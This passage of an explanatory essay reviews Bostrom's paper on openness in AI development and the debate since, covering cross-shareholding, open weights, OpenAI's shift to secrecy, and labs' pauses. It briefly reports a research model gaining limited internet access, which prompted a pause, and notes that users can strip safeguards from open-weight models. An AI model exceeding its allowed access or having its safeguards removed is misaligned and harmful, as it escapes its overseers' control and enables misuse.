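A lab could try to make its openness permanent, for example through a public commitment that would be hard to abandon. A strong enough norm among researchers might have the same effect. If rivals expected to share fully in the benefits even if they lost the race, they would have less reason to put speed before safety. But permanent openness would also make the end of the race closer, and a leader committed to sharing all its research would lose the option to pause.

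A lab that starts open may find it hard to close later. Bostrom says in an endnote that if going from closed to open is easier than the reverse, a lab that starts open gives up a valuable option. Researchers who joined to publish might leave if the lab closed, for instance, and nobody can withdraw what is already public.

### Sharing ownership instead of research

A lab could avoid part of this dilemma by sharing the proceeds of AI rather than the research. At the end of the paper, Bostrom suggests that rival developers own stock in one another. He also mentions joint research ventures, pledges to collaborate, and a trusted third party that could monitor progress at several labs and help settle disputes.

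The race model of Armstrong and colleagues suggests how cross-holdings might help. If two equally valuable labs care only about money and each owns a third of the other, the winner gets two thirds of the prize and the loser one third, so losing is half as good as winning instead of worthless. In the model, this lowers enmity from 1 to 0.5. With *µ* = 1, the risk of disaster falls from 50% to zero if nobody knows any team's capability, and from 67% to 42% if everybody knows all of them. Real labs would gain less, since they also compete for prestige and influence, which shares in a rival do not provide. Armstrong and colleagues listed sharing discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity. So openness may make rivals friendlier even as it narrows the gap between them, and the model does not show which effect is larger.

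Bostrom (2025) later applied similar reasoning to the whole world in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. He proposed that one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation while investors from every country, including rival governments, buy shares. In one version, a single country could own up to 20% of the leading company. Foreign powers that stood to profit from the company's success might then be less desperate to beat it. He does not present this as a sequel to his earlier suggestion about cross-holdings, but both are meant to make losing the race less bad for the losers.

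Here the ownership is open, but the research can remain secret. Bostrom objects to an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics, partly because having staff from all over the world would make it hard to prevent theft of code and models. He also repeats the argument that a leader may need time to pause, but takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several.

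Investors would still need to believe that the host government would not seize the company once it became enormously valuable. Bostrom argues that American property law would protect them more reliably than an international agreement. The United States cut Britain off from nuclear technology in 1946, despite a wartime agreement to continue their cooperation. But the US constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue. The company could add further protection by putting data centres abroad, or by giving a group of countries electronic keys that would let, say, two thirds of them together shut its data centres down.

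Shares would be very unequally distributed, but Bostrom argues that ownership of a nationalised American project would be even more unequal. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. He puts global share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96, because Americans are only 4.2% of the world's population. This comparison measures how widely stakes are held, not who controls the technology.

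Control is the harder problem. Bostrom concedes that the United States might refuse to sell its best systems abroad, and that a rival such as China would probably continue its own project even if it owned shares. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the people who build a superintelligence could make it favour them over the other shareholders. Bostrom answered that officials and heads of charities abuse their positions too, so the objection counts against his model only if companies are worse. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers a government project, but it does not make shareholders more likely to receive what they were promised.

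Another reader thought the model would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors who had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replied that the presumption should be against confiscating what people had earned under the existing rules, though governments could tax extreme gains more heavily. He said he had no "strong or definitive commitment" to the model and wanted people to compare it with the alternatives.

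### The verdict on each kind of openness

Bostrom ends the paper by judging each kind of openness separately. This works only if a lab can reveal one thing without giving away much about the rest. For example, a detailed account of how to control a system may also help others build it.

| What a lab shares | Bostrom's verdict | Main reasons and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good in the near term, potentially dangerous close to advanced AI | Early work would probably spread anyway; late releases could tighten the race |
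| Data | Much like science and code | Privacy may be an obstacle; many data sets suit one application and do little for general research |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Clearly good | The lab must not reveal too much else along with them |
| Capabilities and expectations | Mixed | Society can prepare better, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good | Trust grows, and projects with widely shared goals gain support |

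## How the paper was received and how its arguments have fared, 2016–2026

### Early readers

The first detailed response to Bostrom's paper was *Clopen AI* (2016) by Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. *Clopen AI* regrouped his kinds of openness into technical information, such as research papers, data and source code, and strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and the membership of ethics boards. Krakovna took Bostrom to mean that openness about strategy is probably good at any time, while openness about technique is good early on but may later tighten the AI race. This reading simplifies Bostrom's view, which was mixed on openness about capabilities.

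Krakovna also drew distinctions within the technical group. She thought papers and data were safer to share than code, because researchers often struggle to rebuild a system from a published description. She suggested that a lab could publish the code that defines an AI's objective but withhold the code that pursues it, so that the public could check the goal without being able to run the system. The idea doesn't suit today's language models well, because they learn most of their behaviour from data and human ratings, and no short piece of code sets out their goals.

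A harsher post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, cited Bostrom on the danger of sharing powerful technology. Its main complaint was that OpenAI had turned DeepMind's comfortable lead into a contest. But a second rich lab narrows the lead even if it publishes nothing, so this is mostly an objection to OpenAI's existence. The post's author thought it more likely that neither lab's work was relevant to superintelligence, and that OpenAI was then doing harm by drawing money and talent away from safety research. The labs' systems have since become so capable that their work being irrelevant now looks much less plausible.

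The computer scientist Bill Hibbard took the opposite side. On 16 March, before Bostrom's draft appeared, he replied to Alexander's post in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard 2016). He argued that only a few institutions would have enough computing power to build the first human-level AI, that a secret project of that size would be hard to hide, and that governments could stop it if the public demanded transparency. Hibbard was right that computing power would limit who could compete, but public pressure has not made the leading labs open.

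Bostrom returned to the subject in an interview on the TWIML AI podcast, where he discussed the advantages and disadvantages of open and closed development for nations and research organisations.

### From careless developers to malicious users

EconPapers, a database of economics research, listed 14 citations of Bostrom's paper on 19 March 2025. That count understates the paper's use because the database leaves out much of computer science and AI policy. Still, several of the best-known later works on publishing AI don't cite the paper, and most of them address a different question.

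Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, thank Bostrom for his comments and cite his 2014 book, but not the openness paper. They recommend experimenting with new models of openness, which he would probably have welcomed. But they worry mainly about criminals and hostile governments, while he worried about developers who cut corners to win the race to build advanced AI, so the remedies can differ. Delaying publication by a month may give companies time to defend themselves against an attack, but it does little to preserve a lead in a race that lasts years.

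This became a practical dispute in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the trained weights of the larger versions. The language model wrote fairly convincing text, and OpenAI worried that people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released bigger versions in stages and published the largest in November. Meanwhile, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own copy to show that withholding the model was futile.

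Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, try to explain why researchers disagreed so sharply about openness. They do not cite Bostrom. They suggest that people differ over how the danger of misuse compares with the danger of concentrated power, whether withholding work achieves anything when others can reproduce it, and how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. Somebody who expects such systems soon has reason to practise withholding now, even if current models are harmless. This adds to Bostrom's point that a lab which starts open may find it hard to close, since a lab can practise closing before much depends on it.

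Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, cite the paper only once, for the point that openness lets outsiders see what labs are working on. Both worked at Bostrom's institute. They asked whether publishing a discovery helps attackers or defenders more. The answer depends on whether attackers would have found it anyway, whether they can use it, and whether defenders can find a remedy and get people to adopt it.

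Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse would often be harder to fix than software flaws, and more like flaws in physical locks. Openness often works well for software flaws because a company can write a patch in weeks and send it out automatically. But when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, more often than in computer security. Their conclusion doesn't cover openness as a whole, because they left out the wider benefits of science.

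They also rejected the common excuse for publishing that another group will soon publish the same thing. They argued that researchers should instead ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. This somewhat weakens Bostrom's case for early openness, which assumes that early work would spread by the final stage anyway. If it would spread only because every lab makes the same excuse, a shared rule could stop it. His case is stronger where ideas spread through independent discovery or through staff who change jobs.

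### What trained weights change

Most of the later debate is about releasing trained weights, a kind of openness that Bostrom did not consider. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), most models that people call open source come with only their weights, not the data or code used to create them.

The omission mattered less when training was cheap, because anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the result of the money spent to produce them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, estimated that training the Llama 2 models, which Meta released in 2023, would cost about $6 million at cloud prices (3.3 million processor hours at $1.80 each). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

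As Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out, a new scientific insight is most useful to capable groups that could not quite have found it themselves, while weights are most useful to people who cannot afford to train a model. Publishing a method can help a close rival build a better system, whereas publishing weights gives everyone the existing system but reveals much less about how to build its successor. Open weights therefore probably do less than open science to narrow the gaps between leading developers, and more to spread the ability to misuse AI.

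*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) gave the main reasons for caution. Users can remove a model's safeguards or train it further for harmful tasks, and the developer cannot recall the weights or make people install a corrected version. Seger and colleagues concluded that some highly capable models would be too risky to open "at least initially", but might become safe to release once society had better defences. They do not cite Bostrom's paper, although many of them worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had been part of his institute.

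That seems to reverse Bostrom's advice to be open early and closed late, but he was referring to the age of the whole field, while they were referring to the age of a particular model. A lab could follow both by releasing each model after a delay and lengthening the delay as AI becomes more dangerous.

Kapoor and colleagues, who don't cite Bostrom either, replied that critics had not shown the marginal risk of open weights, meaning the extra harm compared with what people can already do using closed models, search engines or older software. To measure it, a study has to identify a threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show what open models add, consider new defences, and state its assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. In their own preliminary assessment, the marginal risk was considerable for sexual images made without people's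 consent, but small for automated searches for software flaws.

Kapoor and colleagues reached the second verdict in February 2024, and AI has since become much better at finding such flaws. They had said the verdict depended on attack and defence staying roughly in balance. They also set AI takeover scenarios aside in a footnote, so their work doesn't test Bostrom's long-term argument.

Kapoor and colleagues do challenge Bostrom's fear that shared code would give many AIs the same defects. They argue that closed models create this problem too, because thousands of products may depend on one company's system, and that open models reduce it because users can adapt them. This is convincing for differences in behaviour that users deliberately introduce, but less so for a hidden flaw in the original weights, which every adapted copy may inherit.

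### OpenAI's path from open to closed

In January 2020 some people still expected AI research to become ever more open. Reddel (2020) divided openness into eleven dimensions in a bachelor's thesis, *What We Can Do Now About Superintelligence*, and modelled how the field might move among them. In the model, each step towards openness makes the next more likely, until the field gets stuck at complete openness. Reddel therefore advised labs to keep their science, code and data as closed as possible while being fully open about safety techniques and goals. The leading labs had not become locked into openness, and they soon became more secretive.

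OpenAI had written in its Charter of April 2018 that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, while making it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. This is close to Bostrom's distinction between openness about capabilities and openness about safety methods. OpenAI also addressed the race to build AGI, promising that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to succeeding first, it would stop competing and help that project.

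The GPT-2 release was only a partial retreat from openness, since OpenAI described its methods and eventually published the weights. The break came in March 2023, when OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and design, the hardware and computing power, and how the company had assembled the data and trained the system. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. Customers could use GPT-4 through OpenAI's servers but could not download it.

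This looks like the path from open to closed that Bostrom described and Sutskever privately outlined in 2016. It is hard to tell how much safety concerns drove the change. Sutskever said he expected it to become obvious within a few years that open-sourcing AI was unwise. But *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* reports that other observers noticed secrecy arriving just as the models became commercially valuable. OpenAI's need for money had also grown. According to OpenAI, its founders first planned to raise $100 million, but by early 2017 they realised that AGI would require vast computing power and billions of dollars a year. A company that has to earn or attract such sums has a strong reason to keep its methods secret, even if it sees no danger in publishing them.

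OpenAI partly reversed course in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. It kept the training data and much of the method secret, whereas with GPT-2 it had explained the method but at first withheld the weights. The new models were also weaker than its best closed ones. A company can evidently be open about older or smaller systems and closed about its best, rather than moving steadily from open to closed.

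In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion claim against OpenAI (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The claim failed because he had sued too late, so the case did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to be open. Four weeks later a judge dismissed a separate suit in which Musk's AI company, xAI, accused OpenAI of misusing its trade secrets (Stempel, 2026, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*). That case was about protecting secrets, so it did not settle the question either. Neither case gave outsiders a new way to enforce a promise of openness.

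### Racing in secret

If open weights were what kept the leaders from slowing down, open models should be close behind theirs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts the gap at 6 to 12 months, based on measurements published in 2024 and 2025. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open models as catching up within "only a few months". The leaders' real advantage is larger than the gap between released models, because they have stronger unreleased systems.

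In Bostrom's example, a developer needs six months to install and test its controls. A developer with a lead of 6 to 12 months over open models could just about pause for that long before they caught up. But the best closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are much closer to one another than that. If one of these labs paused for six months, another closed lab would probably overtake it before open models did, so open weights are not the main obstacle to a pause by a single leading lab. They would matter more if the leading labs agreed to pause together, because the makers of open models could then overtake them.

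Chinese companies now release the strongest open-weight models, so American labs cannot end the supply of open models by keeping their own closed. Companies also have commercial reasons to release weights. Seger and colleagues pointed out that outsiders' improvements flow back to the original developer, which can also hire people who already know its tools. A company that is behind may use openness to win users from the leaders. Competition can therefore cause openness, just as openness can cause competition, and a close race with many open models does not show whether openness or competition came first.

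Computing power limits how much followers can do with published work. Seger and colleagues expected nearly all advances at the frontier to come from a few labs with the money, chips and staff for huge training runs. But several companies now have enough computing power to compete at the frontier. A useful algorithm could still change which of them leads, so Bostrom's argument applies best to rivals who are already close to the leader.

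In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and critics later cited this decision in a public statement against the company, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

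OpenAI's pause shows that a lab can stop in the middle of a close race, but it lasted 11 days and followed a specific incident, while Bostrom had in mind months of control work. Anthropic's decision fits his argument better, since a lab that promises to stop alone risks losing the lead to a less careful one. The decision is still weak evidence for his theory, because a company might drop such a promise for other reasons, such as investors' expectations or doubts that the pause would help.

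Neither case shows that openness caused the pressure. Both companies reveal little about how they build their best models and still race, so secrecy is clearly not enough to prevent a race when several labs have money, talent and computing power. But Bostrom claimed only that openness would make a race closer. Testing that claim would require knowing how close today's race would be if the labs published more now, or had published less in the past.

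Later events give Bostrom some support. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design OpenAI used for its GPT models, including those that made it a leading rival to Google. If Google had kept the design secret, OpenAI might have needed longer to catch up. But other researchers might have found something similar, and OpenAI still needed a great deal of money and its own discoveries. Openness about science plausibly helped create the present race, though this case cannot show how much.

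### The reply from defenders of open weights

Defenders of open weights can use the same facts to argue that closing models has large drawbacks and little benefit. The leading labs compete in secret, but their secrecy has not produced the long pauses that were supposed to justify it, and the public has to trust what the labs say about their own systems.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that open weights let outside researchers compare a developer's claims with the model's actual behaviour. More people can look for dangerous flaws, including regulators and civil society groups that the developer did not choose. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies often retire closed models, so outsiders can no longer repeat earlier experiments on them. Safety filters can also prevent researchers from studying a model's underlying behaviour. Being able to run a model on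 their own machines gives people some protection if a company changes its terms or refuses to serve them. These benefits are relevant to both the control problem and the political problem.

Much of this would be possible without publishing weights to everybody. Seger and colleagues suggest giving selected researchers deeper access through a secure service, or letting them download a model after a background check. Researchers can often test a model's answers through an online service, but they need its internal numbers to study how it works. The developer may favour friendly researchers, so Seger and colleagues suggest that an independent body could decide who gets access. Until such a body exists, open weights have the advantage that critics do not need the company's permission.

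This reply works best for models that cannot do catastrophic harm. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon needs only a model that is good enough, so a lag of 6 to 12 months gives limited protection once the leading models are that capable. *Beyond the Binary* proposes deciding each release according to demonstrated safety, with different levels of access for different risks. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it is unclear how well safeguards for open models will work, or how much risk open models add beyond that of closed ones.
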